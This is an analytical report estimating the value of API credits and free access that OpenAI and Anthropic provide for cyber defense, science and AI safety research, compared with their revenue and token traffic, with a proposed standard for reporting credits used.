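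Adding the companies' counts together would be a mistake because Google's monthly total includes consumer products and OpenAI's API figure does not, the dates are months apart, and the companies' models split text into tokens differently. It is also unclear whether OpenAI's figure includes use sold through partners such as Microsoft. Google's API count covers only Google's own models, so it avoids one overlap by leaving out the Claude models that Google Cloud sells for Anthropic.

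### Converting credits to tokens

To convert a dollar amount to tokens, divide it by the blended price:

**Blended price = (input tokens × input price + output tokens × output price) ÷ total tokens**

Claude Mythos Preview, the model in Project Glasswing, costs $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens. If recipients use three input tokens for every output token, four million tokens cost (3 × $25) + $125 = $200, or $50 per million.

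**$100 million ÷ $50 per million tokens = 2 trillion tokens**

Google's APIs process that many in 63 minutes. If the roughly 200 organizations in Glasswing split the credits equally, each would get 10 billion tokens. Pichai reported that more than 2,000 businesses had each used over 100 billion tokens on Google Cloud in the year to July.

GPT-6 Astra is the natural model to use for pricing the $1 billion pledge. OpenAI sells it at $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens. At the same three-to-one mix of input to output, the blended price is $20 per million, so $1 billion buys 50 trillion tokens. That is about 26 hours of Google's API traffic, or a little over two days of OpenAI's at its March rate. This assumes the whole pledge pays for model use, though it may also cover training and support.

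Using other OpenAI models would change the result moderately. On Daybreak Red, the more expensive cybersecurity model, $1 billion would buy about 36 trillion tokens. On the newer GPT-6.2 Astra, it would buy about 63 trillion if its standard price is half its fast-service price, as it is for GPT-6 Astra.

The credits for safety research buy far less. At $20 per million tokens, the $9.5 million ceiling estimated earlier for the two companies' research programs would buy 475 billion tokens, about as many as Google's API processes in 15 minutes.

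A three-to-one mix is reasonable for short exchanges but not for agents. In the 20-step task above, the model reads 119 tokens for each one it writes, and 94% of what it reads is cached. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI charges $12.50 per million tokens to store new input and $1 per million to read it again. The task would cost:

| Type of token | Number | Price per million | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| New input, stored for reuse | 69,000 | $12.50 | $0.86 |
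| Cached input | 1,121,000 | $1.00 | $1.12 |
| Output | 10,000 | $50.00 | $0.50 |
| Total | 1,200,000 | $2.07 (blended) | $2.48 |

At $2.07 per million tokens, $1 billion buys about 483 trillion, nearly ten times the first estimate. If Anthropic discounts cached input on Mythos Preview by the same proportion, the $100 million in Glasswing credits would buy about 19 trillion tokens instead of 2 trillion.

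Caching has this effect only because agents process far more input than they produce output. If 90% of the input were cached but the ratio of input to output tokens stayed at three to one, the blended price would fall from $20 to about $14, since output makes up most of the bill.

| Credits and model | Assumed use | Blended price per million | Tokens | Equivalent in Google's API traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
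| $100 million, Mythos Preview | Three to one, no caching | $50 | 2 trillion | 1 hour |
| $1 billion, GPT-6 Astra | Three to one, no caching | $20 | 50 trillion | 26 hours |
| $1 billion, GPT-6 Astra | Three to one, 90% of input cached | $14 | 71 trillion | 37 hours |
| $1 billion, GPT-6 Astra | 20-step agent task | $2.07 | 483 trillion | 10 days |
| $1 billion, GPT-6 Luna | Three to one, no caching | $0.20 | 5,000 trillion | 109 days |

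The last row is unrealistic for serious security work, but it shows that model choice can matter more than caching. A defender could use a cheap model to sort through a large codebase and an expensive one to examine the suspicious parts.

A sales pitch by Pichai suggests that large customers pay much less than $20 per million tokens. In May he said that top companies process about 1 trillion tokens a day and could save over $1 billion a year by moving 80% of their work from other frontier models to Gemini 3.5 Flash. That 80% is 292 trillion tokens a year, so the saving is about $3.40 per million. He also said that Flash costs less than half as much as comparable models, which means these companies were paying at most about $7 per million. If Google exaggerated the saving, which it had a reason to do, the true price would be even lower.

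Reversing the calculation gives a rough token count for Anthropic. If pay-per-use customers supplied 79% of its third-quarter revenue, as they did over the first nine months of 2026, they paid $13.4 billion. At a blended price of $8 per million tokens, the price of Claude Opus 5.5 with a three-to-one mix, they used about 1.7 quadrillion tokens, or 13 billion a minute. At $2 per million, they used about 51 billion a minute. Revenue therefore doesn't show whether Anthropic processes more or fewer tokens than Google's APIs.

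### Free use for commercial reasons

Most people who use a chatbot don't pay for it. ChatGPT had more than 900 million weekly users in March and over 50 million subscribers, so about 94% of users had no subscription of their own, though some may have had an account through an employer. By September 29, ChatGPT had 1.2 billion weekly users, according to Engadget's *OpenAI Dev Day 2026* (2026). The Gemini app passed a billion monthly users in October, but Rijo notes that Alphabet's results don't include the number who pay.

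If 1.1 billion free users each sent only ten messages a week and each message used 2,000 tokens (both assumed), they would use 22 trillion tokens a week. That is 11 times as many tokens as the Glasswing credits would buy at the three-to-one price.

Anthropic has far fewer free users than OpenAI, but serving them is a growing expense. Tom's Hardware's upper estimate of that cost rose from $119 million in the first half of 2025 to $640 million in the first half of 2026. For every dollar Anthropic spent serving paying customers, it spent up to 27 cents on free users, compared with up to 12 cents a year earlier. At Anthropic's average serving cost of 14.6 cents per dollar of sales, $640 million would provide about $4.4 billion of use at the prices customers pay, nearly four times the total OpenAI and Anthropic have pledged to cyber defenders.

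This free use counts as commercial because developers offer it mainly to win customers or sell advertising. OpenAI describes ChatGPT's consumer audience as "a powerful distribution channel into the workplace". Its trial of ads in ChatGPT reached an annual revenue rate of more than $100 million in under six weeks. Google is starting to place ads in AI Overviews and AI Mode, its conversational search, and people click on ads in AI Mode about as often as on ordinary search ads, according to the trade publication AdExchanger. Google also keeps better models for paying users. Consumers need a paid plan to use Gemini 4 Argon, which it released in October.

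Counting free chatbots as subsidized research access would make the total so large that even a tenfold increase in credits for safety research would barely change it. Free chatbots may well do a lot of good, including for some researchers, and OpenAI argues that putting AI in people's hands early is the fastest way to spread its benefits. But free email and web search also do a lot of good, and few people would call them a research subsidy.

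Startup credits are commercial for a similar reason. A young company builds its product on one developer's models while the credits last, and by the time they run out, switching takes work. The developer gives up some revenue early in the hope of gaining a long-term customer.

Promotional credits are even more closely tied to sales. Anthropic subscribers earn them for actions such as turning on a new feature or referring a friend. A subscriber earns the referral credit when the friend starts paying, not when the free trial begins. The credit covers extra usage but not the subscription fee, so it can also get subscribers used to spending beyond their plan.

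Governments have received some of the steepest discounts. In August 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each offered US federal agencies a year of access for $1. Agencies could use the models for everyday administration, and the companies could hope to renew at a higher price. These offers therefore count as commercial too, unlike OpenAI's half-price Daybreak Blue, which is specifically for cyber defense.

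## What is reported about credits actually used

Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic appears to have published a dollar total for the credits recipients have used in any of their subsidy programs. Both have published results, such as the number of software flaws found or researchers enrolled, but these can't be converted into dollar amounts. The clearest dollar figure for free use comes from the theft of METR's API key, which attackers used to spend about $600,000 of donated credits.

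### Results from Project Glasswing

Anthropic promised when it launched Glasswing to report within 90 days on what it had learned and which vulnerabilities had been fixed, but it made no similar promise about spending.

Anthropic reported the first results in May, after six weeks. It said about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities of high or critical severity, and most had found hundreds each. Cloudflare, which runs network services for websites, found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them serious. Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in one version of its Firefox browser, more than ten times as many as it had found in an earlier version with an older Claude model.

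The partners evidently used the model a lot, but the cost of the work can't be calculated from the number of flaws found. As an invented example, if each serious flaw took $500 of credits to find, finding 10,000 would have used $5 million. At $5,000 each, the total would have been $50 million. Both totals fit within the $100 million pledge. A partner could also spend heavily on scanning well-written code and find almost nothing.

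By May, Anthropic itself had run Mythos Preview on more than 1,000 open-source projects and collected 23,019 possible vulnerabilities, 6,202 of which the model rated high or critical. Reviewers, mostly from six outside security firms, checked 1,752 of the 6,202 and confirmed that 1,587 were real and 1,094 were serious. Anthropic didn't specify in its update how it paid for these scans, but if it charged them to the $100 million, it left less for the partners.

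Patrick Garrity, a researcher at the security company VulnCheck, compared Anthropic's totals with its ledger of individual flaws. The September figures come from Garrity's *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (2026), and the November figures come from Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026).

| | Early September 2026 | November 2, 2026 |
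|---|---|---|
| Findings Anthropic reported | 26,153 | 37,966 |
| Findings listed in the ledger | 2,736 | 7,349 |
| Findings marked as fixed | 202 | 217 |

Of the 7,349 findings in the November ledger, 1,654 were duplicates and Anthropic had withdrawn 419. Maintainers had fixed 4% of the remaining 5,276. The true proportion may be higher, because some maintainers patch a flaw without announcing it.

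Infosecurity Magazine attributes all 37,966 findings to Glasswing, but the totals appear to continue the count from Anthropic's own open-source scans, which stood at 23,019 in May, rather than a count of what the partners found in their own code. If so, Garrity's work is a good check on Anthropic's scanning but provides little evidence of how the partners used their credits.

The low number of fixes also isn't evidence that credits went unused. Glasswing could use its entire $100 million in credits and still produce few fixes, because a model can find flaws much faster than people can check and repair them. In May, serious flaws took an average of two weeks to patch, and some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down its reports. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the widely used data-transfer tool cURL, received 45 reports and had analyzed 34 by early November. He found that 19 weren't vulnerabilities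 and confirmed six as low-severity.

### Results from OpenAI's academic pilot

OpenAI has published more about how people used its free accounts. Its study of about 1,800 participants counted their messages and sorted them by purpose. EconoTimes reports that participants also estimated that the same work, at the same quality, would have taken nearly twice as long without AI.

That estimate is weak evidence of the benefit, because OpenAI did not compare the participants with a separate group working without ChatGPT. The participants had also applied for the program, so they may have been more enthusiastic about AI than other scientists. Even an accurate estimate of time saved would not measure how much they used the model to save it.

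OpenAI has not reported how much participants used, but it has said that most would have stayed within the limits of the cheaper Plus plan. To know this, it must have compared their use with those limits, so it probably has the data to calculate a total. Outsiders can't calculate one from this statement alone, because "most" could mean 51% or 95% of participants, and the rest could account for most of the tokens.

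### Smaller programs

Less is public about the other programs. OpenAI named four recipients of its cybersecurity grants without saying how much each received. Anthropic has invited applications for research on rare genetic diseases, with up to $50,000 in credits for each project over six months. That is two and a half times the usual maximum in its AI for Science program, but the offer does not state a total for all projects.

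Anthropic has also published a count of recipients for Claude for Nonprofits, which falls outside the definition of subsidized access used here. About 25,000 nonprofits use the program, and most have fewer than 10 staff, according to Boston 25 News' *Anthropic expands AI support for nonprofits as it files to sell shares*. Even if the program qualified, this count would not be enough to value it, because a food bank that drafts one newsletter a month counts the same as a charity that analyzes hundreds of laws.

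Some awarded credits may go unused because the recipient is waiting for permission to do the work. In *The Technical Problems of AI Safety are Solved*, Davis quotes Anthropic acknowledging that its safeguards can block legitimate defenders and researchers. Anthropic runs programs to verify such users, but a review can take days or weeks, and the programs don't cover every plan or platform. A biologist with $20,000 in credits and six months to spend them would lose part of that time if the model refused her questions until Anthropic approved her.

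### How free credits appear in company accounts

Free credits are normally hard to identify in a company's financial statements. Under US accounting rules, revenue is what a company expects to receive from its customers, so free use by a grant recipient adds nothing to it. The company still pays for the processors and electricity, but that cost becomes part of a much larger computing expense.

The doctoral student in the earlier example used $500 of credits, which cost the developer $73 to serve. The developer would add that $73 to its expenses, but its revenue would not change and the $500 would not appear anywhere.

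Credits that come with a purchase are accounted for differently but are just as hard to identify. If a customer pays $900 for $1,000 worth of use, the developer generally spreads the $900 over the full $1,000 of use. The accounts then contain $900 of revenue and no separate entry for the $100 discount.

Companies also don't have to list every small expense separately. If Glasswing's partners had used the full $100 million in credits by the end of September, serving them would have cost Anthropic about $15 million at its average serving cost for the first half of 2026. That is less than 0.1% of the nearly $19 billion it spent on computing and infrastructure in the first nine months of the year. Mythos Preview may cost more to run than the average model, but even several times this amount would be easy to overlook.

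More is reported about donations than about credits used. Anthropic recorded about $2 billion in donation-matching charges in the third quarter of 2026, which Sacra classes as non-cash charitable contributions. According to Hürriyet Daily News' *Anthropic commits 5 percent of its stock to a new ‘public benefit’*, the charges come from a program in which employees pledge some of their shares to charity and Anthropic matches the pledge. About half of the staff take part.

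The $2 billion gift of shares is 20 times the Glasswing pledge at list price and more than 130 times the pledge at the average serving cost. Its size and form make it easier to find in the accounts than the pledge. It should not count toward subsidized access, because shares given to charity don't pay for model use unless the charity sells them and spends the proceeds on it.

Cash gifts are even easier to trace. Anthropic reported how much of the $4 million it donated alongside Glasswing went to each recipient, but for the credits it gave only an overall ceiling of $100 million.

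An official figure on free credits would most likely appear in Anthropic's filing with the securities regulator. Sacra's summary of the company's finances gives amounts for revenue, computing and donation matching, but none for research credits. This is only weak evidence that the filing has no such figure, because a summary for investors would probably leave out a small expense.

The filing does cover some forms of outside access. thezvi concludes from a close reading that Anthropic is willing to accept embedded evaluators, presumably outside testers who work inside the company, without waiting for the rest of the industry. That commitment has no dollar value attached.

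Anthropic can estimate forgone revenue when the amount matters to investors. According to Sacra, the company calculated that price cuts lowered its revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters. Estimating this for free credits would be simpler in one respect, because Anthropic already has to deduct each use from the recipient's balance.

### Evidence from recipients

Researchers often thank a company for API credits in a paper's acknowledgments, so a search of acknowledgments would produce a list of funded projects. But acknowledgments rarely have to state an amount, so the same wording could refer to $200 or $20,000 in credits.

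A search would also miss failed projects, ongoing projects and security work that never becomes a paper. Even when a paper gives an amount, it may be the amount received rather than the amount used. A search could also count the same grant more than once, since a lab that publishes three papers with the help of one $1,000 grant may thank the company in each.

US accounting rules require nonprofits to show donated goods and services separately from cash gifts, so a large donation of model use could appear in their accounts. But a nonprofit may combine credits from several companies with other technology donations, and many small nonprofits don't publish audited accounts. US tax returns are less helpful because they normally leave donated services out of revenue.

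This evidence can be limited even when a recipient is open about its funding. METR, for example, names the companies that give it tokens and describes the amount as significant, but it has given no annual total.

A token count would be much more useful than an acknowledgment. Sacra reports that Anthropic has published one for its own project, in which about 950 Claude agents used 210 million tokens over 21 hours to search biological data. If the search used three input tokens for every output token and no caching, it would have cost about $1,700 at Claude Opus 5.5's list price, or $4,200 at Fable 5.1's. The project isn't subsidized access because Anthropic ran it, but grant recipients could report their token use in the same way.

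### Reasons for not publishing

Neither company appears to have explained why it doesn't publish totals for credits used. At least three reasons are plausible, and publishing annual totals for each program would address most of those concerns.

Security is the best reason to withhold details about individual recipients. Anthropic did not name the roughly 150 organizations it added to Glasswing in June, and it estimated that a major attack on most of them could affect more than 100 million people. If a water utility had received $50,000 in credits and used none, publishing that would suggest to attackers that its software still had unfixed flaws.

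A total for all 200 organizations would not expose any of them in this way. Anthropic already publishes aggregate statistics on vulnerabilities while withholding the details of most of them until users have had time to install a fix.

Totals can still reveal an individual recipient's use if a program has very few members. With only two recipients, each could subtract its own use from the total to learn the other's. A developer could avoid this by combining the totals of small programs or rounding the figures.

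Commercial secrecy is a weaker reason to withhold these figures. A developer might want to hide its serving costs, discounts or the demand for a new model from competitors, but the list-price value of credits used doesn't reveal serving costs or what any paying customer was charged. Publishing tokens as well as dollars would reveal the average price that recipients paid in credits, but competitors could estimate much of that from the public price list.

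Anthropic and OpenAI have disclosed information that seems more sensitive than credit usage. Anthropic's investors know what share of its revenue comes from its five largest customers, and OpenAI has published how much AI its median researcher uses each day.

Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) describes a pilot in which three outside groups designed their own studies of Claude usage. Anthropic collected the data and gave the groups aggregate results to analyze independently. Reporting total credits used would require much less detail than those studies did.

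The third reason for not reporting the amount used is that the sums are too small to matter. This is reasonable for financial statements, which are meant to inform investors, but less convincing for a program that the company publicized as worth $100 million or $1 billion.

The work should also be modest, at least for credits. Free accounts and discounts take more effort, because the developer has to price use that it didn't bill as usual. OpenAI's comparison of the academic pilot with Plus limits suggests that it has already done part of this work.

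A developer might also worry that low use would make its pledge look inflated. If recipients had used $20 million of a $100 million pledge, critics could call the announcement misleading. If the low use had an innocent explanation, such as slow approvals or too few people to check the results, the developer could publish it alongside the figure.

### A minimum standard for reporting

A useful annual report would need only a few numbers for each program. The example below uses invented amounts for a program similar to Glasswing.

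| Figure | Example |
|---|---|
| Pledged, with start and end dates | $100 million, April 2026 to March 2027 |
| Awarded | $80 million, to 200 organizations |
| Used, at list price | $45 million, by 160 organizations |
| Expired unused | $5 million |
| Tokens used, by model | 900 billion, all on Mythos Preview |
| Share of use by the ten largest recipients | 60% |

With these figures, a reader could calculate that $20 million of the pledge had not been awarded, that 40 organizations had used nothing, and that $30 million in awarded credits was still available. The last row would show why the average of about $280,000 per active organization is misleading: the ten largest used $2.7 million each, and the other 150 used $120,000 each.

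Discounted programs would also need to report how much recipients paid, so that readers could subtract it. Programs based on free accounts would need to report the number of accounts in regular use and the value, at API prices, of the tokens those accounts used. A developer that supports several kinds of work should report AI safety, cyber defense and academic science separately.

Anthropic could publish such a table in its annual public benefit report, which it intends as "an honest accounting of our work". In the foreword to the first, the *2026 Public Benefit Report* (2026), the company's president, Daniela Amodei, credits defenders who used Claude with finding more than 33,000 serious security flaws. The value of the free credits behind that work could appear beside the number of flaws. OpenAI could add the same figures to its updates on Daybreak and the academic program, and groups that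 grade AI companies on transparency could ask both companies for them.

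## Estimating the subsidized share

Subsidized access probably equals about 0.8% of what OpenAI and Anthropic will earn between September 2026 and February 2027, with a plausible range of 0.16% to 2%. OpenAI's $1 billion pledge to cyber defenders makes up three quarters of the central estimate. Without it, the share at each company would be about 0.2%.

### Pledges as a share of revenue

Anthropic has pledged $150 million in credits to cyber defenders. That equals 0.45% of its revenue for the first nine months of 2026, which was $33.24 billion according to Financial Express (2026). Without the $35 million fund for open-source security that Anthropic announced in August, the share would be 0.35%.

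The subsidized share is small partly because Anthropic has grown so fast. Sacra puts Anthropic's revenue for the same months of 2025 at $2.545 billion, and $150 million would have been 5.9% of that. A developer's subsidized share can fall even as it gives away more each year, if its revenue grows faster than its subsidies.

OpenAI wants recipients to use its $1 billion pledge within six months. At the third-quarter pace of $10 billion a quarter, the pledge would equal 5% of the company's $20 billion in revenue over that period. The more recent *OpenAI Trails Internal Targets in Year-End Push to Increase Revenue* (2026), a Wall Street Journal report carried by Hindustan Times, puts annualized revenue at $50 billion at the end of November, about the same as two months earlier. If revenue stays at that rate, it will total $25 billion over the six months, and the pledge will equal 4% of it.

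The November figure was nearly 20% below OpenAI's internal outlook. If sales had met the outlook, the pledge would equal 3.2% of revenue rather than 4%, so weak sales make the same subsidy look more generous. The share also depends on how OpenAI counts partner sales. If its customers pay 40% more than its revenue shows, the most that press accounts suggest, the share falls from 4% to 2.9%.

OpenAI's share is still far larger than Anthropic's when both are measured over the same months. Business Today's *OpenAI’s revenue hits $10 billion, but its losses are still staggering* reports that OpenAI's revenue grew 18% in the second quarter, which puts its first-quarter revenue at about $5.7 billion and its nine-month total at $22.4 billion. The $1 billion is 4.5% of that total, ten times Anthropic's 0.45%.

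The other programs are much smaller. OpenAI's commitment of more than $250 million to outside science comes to about $15 million a month, or 0.35% of its revenue, if it spreads the money evenly from August 2026 through 2027. Both companies' AI safety credits and fellowships total at most $9.5 million a year, or 0.007% of their combined revenue of about $130 billion a year at current rates.

### Low, central and high estimates

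The estimates below cover September 2026 through February 2027, the six months OpenAI has set for its $1 billion. They assume revenue of $25 billion for OpenAI and $40 billion for Anthropic over that period. The Anthropic figure is half the $80 billion in annualized revenue that Sacra estimates the company had reached by the end of October. Subsidies are valued at list price.

| Assumption | Low | Central | High |
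|---|---|---|---|
| Part of each pledge or program that recipients use in the six months | 20% | 50% | 100% |
| Part of OpenAI's $1 billion that subsidizes model use | 25% | 80% | 100% |
| OpenAI's $25 million in AWS credits | Inside the $1 billion | Inside the $1 billion | Additional |
| Free use by outside evaluators, per developer | $75,000 | $500,000 | $3 million |

The rates of use are guesses. The 25% in the second row is what remains if half of OpenAI's pledge pays for training and support and OpenAI counts half-price access at full price. The 80% figure applies if training and support take a fifth of the money and the rest is a true subsidy.

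All three estimates use the same figures for the other programs. OpenAI's science commitment provides $88 million over six months. Safety credits and fellowships come to at most $2 million for OpenAI, whose fellowship falls entirely within the period, and at most $3.5 million for Anthropic. Anthropic's credits for scientists come to $1 million if it funds 100 projects a year.

| Developer and purpose | Most that recipients could use | Low | Central | High |
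|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, cyber defense | $1.036 billion | 0.21% | 1.6% | 4.1% |
| OpenAI, academic science | $88 million | 0.07% | 0.18% | 0.35% |
| OpenAI, AI safety | $5 million | 0.002% | 0.006% | 0.02% |
| **OpenAI, total** | $1.129 billion | **0.28%** | **1.8%** | **4.5%** |
| Anthropic, cyber defense | $150 million | 0.08% | 0.19% | 0.38% |
| Anthropic, academic science | $1 million | Under 0.001% | 0.001% | 0.003% |
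| Anthropic, AI safety | $6.5 million | 0.002% | 0.006% | 0.02% |
| **Anthropic, total** | $158 million | **0.08%** | **0.19%** | **0.39%** |
| **Both companies** | $1.287 billion | **0.16%** | **0.81%** | **2.0%** |

The central estimate is $529 million of subsidized use, compared with $65 billion of revenue. Cyber defense accounts for 91% of the subsidy and academic science for 8%. AI safety gets less than 1%, or about $4 million.

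The high estimate for Anthropic is almost certainly too high, because Glasswing's partners began using their credits in April and any credits they used before September fall outside the period.

The value of OpenAI's free accounts offers a check on its science figure. If all 200,000 planned accounts were open, they would be worth about $45 million over six months at subscription prices, close to the central estimate of $44 million. At API prices and the pilot's average message rate, they would be worth $11 million, which is below the low estimate.

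A few heavy users could push the value back up. Futurism reports an estimate by the research company SemiAnalysis that a $200 ChatGPT Pro subscription can cost OpenAI as much as $14,000 at maximum use. If that figure is monthly, like the price, and 1% of the 20,000 scientists who joined on the original terms used their accounts that heavily, those 200 scientists would cost OpenAI about $17 million in six months.

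### How the assumptions change the result

The next table starts with the two largest sums, OpenAI's $1 billion and Anthropic's $150 million, and changes one assumption at a time. The percentages are shares of six months' revenue.

| Assumption | OpenAI's $1 billion | Anthropic's $150 million |
|---|---|---|
| Recipients use everything, at list price | 4.0% | 0.38% |
| Recipients use half | 2.0% | 0.19% |
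| A fifth of OpenAI's pledge pays for training and support | 3.2% | No change |
| OpenAI counts half-price use at full price | 2.0% | No change |
| Only use that recipients would not have bought anyway counts, assumed to be half | 2.0% | 0.19% |
| Use counts at a serving cost of 14.6 cents per dollar | 0.6% | 0.05% |

These effects multiply. If a fifth of the $1 billion goes to training, recipients use half of the rest, and they would have bought half of that use anyway, the extra access is worth $200 million, or 0.8% of OpenAI's revenue.

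Purchases that recipients would have made anyway probably matter most for Glasswing, whose partners include Apple, Microsoft and Google. If these partners would have paid for all their use, Anthropic's pledges would create at most $50 million of extra access, or 0.13% of revenue, and Anthropic would have given up as much as $100 million in sales. A subsidy to rich customers can therefore cost the developer a lot while adding little access. OpenAI's half-price offer of Daybreak Blue to governments has the same weakness, since an agency that had already budgeted for the full price would save money but might not increase its use.

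The serving-cost row compares a cost with sales, so it doesn't mean that recipients get a smaller share of the company's model use.

A dollar of use could also cost Anthropic more than 14.6 cents. OnlyCFO's *Anthropic's S-1* recalculates the company's gross margin with half of research and development counted as a cost of sales, because over 80% of third-quarter revenue came from models less than six months old. The margin falls to about 55.5%, so a dollar of use would cost 44.5 cents and Anthropic's pledges would cost it 0.17% of revenue. OnlyCFO calls the one-half share arbitrary, and it is probably too high for this purpose, because Anthropic would have developed the models even if it offered no research credits.

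The 14.6 cents used for OpenAI is Anthropic's figure. The research group Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI spent $4 billion running models during the part of 2025 when GPT-5 was its main model, but that estimate includes free users as well as paying ones and is now a year old.

The estimate depends most on how much of the $1 billion OpenAI pledged is actually used. With the other central assumptions unchanged, OpenAI's total subsidized share is 0.8% if recipients use a fifth of the pledge and 3.4% if they use all of it. Doubling every safety program would add only 0.006 percentage points.

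The $1 billion is also temporary. Over a full year it equals 2% of OpenAI's revenue at the current rate, not 4%. If OpenAI doesn't renew it, the central estimate of the company's subsidized share drops from 1.8% to about 0.2% in March 2027, the same as Anthropic's. OpenAI's Daybreak page lists $17 million in credits and direct help for open-source projects, with 41 projects under review. This support would add less than 0.1 percentage points even if none of it overlaps with the other pledges.

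### Why the share can be smaller in tokens

At GPT-6 Astra's list price, with three input tokens for every output token and no caching, the $1 billion pledge would buy 50 trillion tokens. OpenAI's API handled 15 billion tokens a minute in March, which is about 3,900 trillion over six months at that rate. The pledge would equal 1.3% of the API's traffic, compared with 4% of revenue. If traffic has since grown to 25 billion tokens a minute, in line with revenue, the pledge would equal 0.8% of traffic.

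The two shares differ because the tokens OpenAI would give away cost more than the average token it sells. In March the company earned $2 billion and its API processed about 670 trillion tokens. If all of that revenue had come from the API, the average price would have been about $3 per million tokens. The real average was lower because much of the revenue came from ChatGPT subscriptions. Astra costs $20 per million tokens at the assumed mix.

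An average below $3 is plausible given OpenAI's price list. *OpenAI API pricing in 2026* (Adi, 2026) gives early September prices for two cheaper models, which at the same mix work out to $4.50 per million tokens for GPT-5.6 Terra and $0.45 for GPT-5.6 Luna. Caching lowers the average further.

The gap at Anthropic is similar. The $100 million in Glasswing credits equals 0.25% of the company's six-month revenue of $40 billion and buys about 2 trillion tokens of Claude Mythos Preview. If that revenue comes from tokens sold at an average of $8 per million, those 2 trillion tokens equal 0.04% of Anthropic's paid traffic. At a lower average price, the paid traffic would be larger and the share smaller.

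But defenders may use cheaper tokens. ITPro's *OpenAI says some researchers are blowing through $7,000 in AI tokens* cites an index of what businesses pay for tokens, which fell from more than $2 per million in June to 99 cents in early September. At $1 to $2 per million, $1 billion buys 500 to 1,000 trillion tokens. That is 13% to 26% of OpenAI's API traffic at the March rate, or 8% to 15% at the higher rate.

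The share in tokens would then be larger than the share in dollars, partly because OpenAI's revenue includes subscriptions and its API traffic does not. Long agent tasks reread the same code many times, which could easily bring defenders' average price down to this level. The share in dollars is therefore the better measure of how much OpenAI is giving away.

### Comparison with other estimates

The closest published estimate comes from Tom's Hardware, which calculated that all free access to Claude cost Anthropic at most $640 million in the first half of 2026. That is 3.9% of revenue, ten times the high estimate for Anthropic in the table above.

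The Tom's Hardware figure is what all use of the free chatbot cost Anthropic, while the table counts only access for safety, security and science, valued at list price. At serving cost, the central estimate for Anthropic's subsidized access is about $11 million over six months, so all free use could cost more than 50 times as much.

The $640 million is a useful check. If Anthropic records the cost of research credits together with other free use, the credits must have cost less than 3.9% of its revenue, and probably far less, since millions of people use the free chatbot.

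### Whether a small share means low priority

Critics can point to the companies' other spending. Digiday's *Anthropic’s ad bill is soaring, according to IPO filing* (2026) reports that Anthropic spent $147 million on advertising in 2025, close to the $150 million it has pledged in cyber credits. Its marketing and advertising costs in the first half of 2026 were $273 million higher than a year earlier. Anthropic pays for advertising in cash, whereas serving $150 million of credits would cost it about $22 million at its average cost.

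Anthropic has given up larger sums for commercial reasons. The roughly $600 million in revenue it lost to price cuts is four times its cyber pledges. Sacra reports that Anthropic also committed an initial $100 million, the same amount as the Glasswing credits, to training, technical support and joint marketing with the companies that help sell Claude.

The case for more subsidized access is strongest for AI safety research, which gets about $6 for every $100,000 of revenue at each company. Increasing this support to ten times the central estimate would take another $34 million of credits over six months across the companies. Serving those credits might cost about $5 million, so cost is evidently not what keeps these programs small.

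thezvi reads Anthropic's public filing as playing down its willingness to pay real costs for safety. This is weak evidence about spending, because Anthropic wrote the filing for investors, who might not welcome such a promise. A low subsidized share also says nothing about the safety research that the companies' own staff do.

One reply is that defenders lack people more than they lack tokens. According to Axios' *OpenAI launches plan to protect critical infrastructure from AI cyberattacks* (2026), infrastructure operators have long lacked the budget, manpower and time to improve their defenses. OpenAI acknowledges that access is useful only if defenders have the training and support to use it.

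Slow repairs are another limit. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic Cyber Mission enlists CrowdStrike, Hitachi to defend grids*, explains that operators often can't take industrial systems offline to patch them, so known flaws can stay open for years. AllMind AI's *Five Reasons Anthropic Kept Its Cybersecurity Breakthrough Invite-Only* cites the researcher Nicholas Carlini, who said that more than 99% of the flaws Anthropic's model had found were unpatched when the company announced Glasswing in April. Few patches were to be expected by then, because many of the flaws had been found only weeks earlier. But six months later, Anthropic wrote that the project had not reduced cyber risk enough, even though finding vulnerabilities was easier than ever.

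The cost of finding flaws supports this reply. Help Net Security reports that Glasswing's partners found at least 129,000 verified vulnerabilities between April and July. Even if they had used the entire $100 million in credits by then, they would have spent an average of at most $775 per vulnerability. At that price, a larger scanning budget would mostly add to the backlog of flaws waiting to be fixed.

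The shortage of labor doesn't fully excuse the companies, because they could pay for labor. With Glasswing, Anthropic offered up to 25 times as much in credits as in cash. If maintainers mainly lack time, more of the help should be money for salaries. OpenAI's $1 billion may be better balanced if it includes training and technical support.

Tokens could also become the main limit again. Johnson (2026) reports in *Anthropic rolls out program for ‘long-term commitment’ to secure critical infrastructure* that Anthropic's long-term goal is to automate most of the sorting and patching of flaws. If agents write and test most fixes, defenders will need fewer hours of labor per flaw and more model use.

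Axios reported that researchers who study AI itself have requested model weights. No amount of API credit can give them access to weights, so the subsidized share is close to irrelevant for work that depends on them.

A single test of an AI agent can cost ten times the usual $1,000 grant, so the small subsidized share constrains evaluators and researchers who study agents. The charge that this small share reflects low priority is therefore more convincing for AI safety than for cyber defense, where the pledges are far larger and recipients already have more findings than they can fix.

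### Credits as marketing

Free credits can also win customers. Futurism quotes a Reddit user who compares AI companies to drug dealers, who give the product away and raise the price once people are hooked. The predicted price increase doesn't fit 2026 very well, since OpenAI and Anthropic have both cut prices.

Who gets the help and what the companies sell are better evidence. According to Hindustan Times, OpenAI is preparing models for newer markets such as cybersecurity, so its $1 billion in help introduces thousands of possible buyers to a product line it wants to expand. Its discount for governments covers only Daybreak Blue, much as a shop might discount its basic model to attract buyers for the better one.

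Anthropic's infrastructure program also involves its business partners. Constantin reports that Hitachi signed a strategic partnership with Anthropic in May, joined Glasswing in June and became a founding partner of the infrastructure program in October. Two other founding partners, Deloitte and PwC, are large users of Claude, and Sacra reports that PwC builds it into work for clients. Anthropic didn't say who would pay for the program's computing, so some of what looks like aid could be ordinary sales.

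Repairing a flaw is useful even if the company that helped had a commercial motive. OpenAI says that after the attacks on US water systems, utilities used its free credits and technical help to review code, develop patches and confirm fixes without interrupting water service. The 129,000 vulnerabilities are also evidence of benefit, but the count comes from Anthropic, and verifying a flaw helps only once someone fixes it.

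The reach of Anthropic's program for state and local governments is less certain. Constantin writes that the company has given models and support to more than half of US states, while Johnson writes that it has offered them, so the count may include states that never used them.

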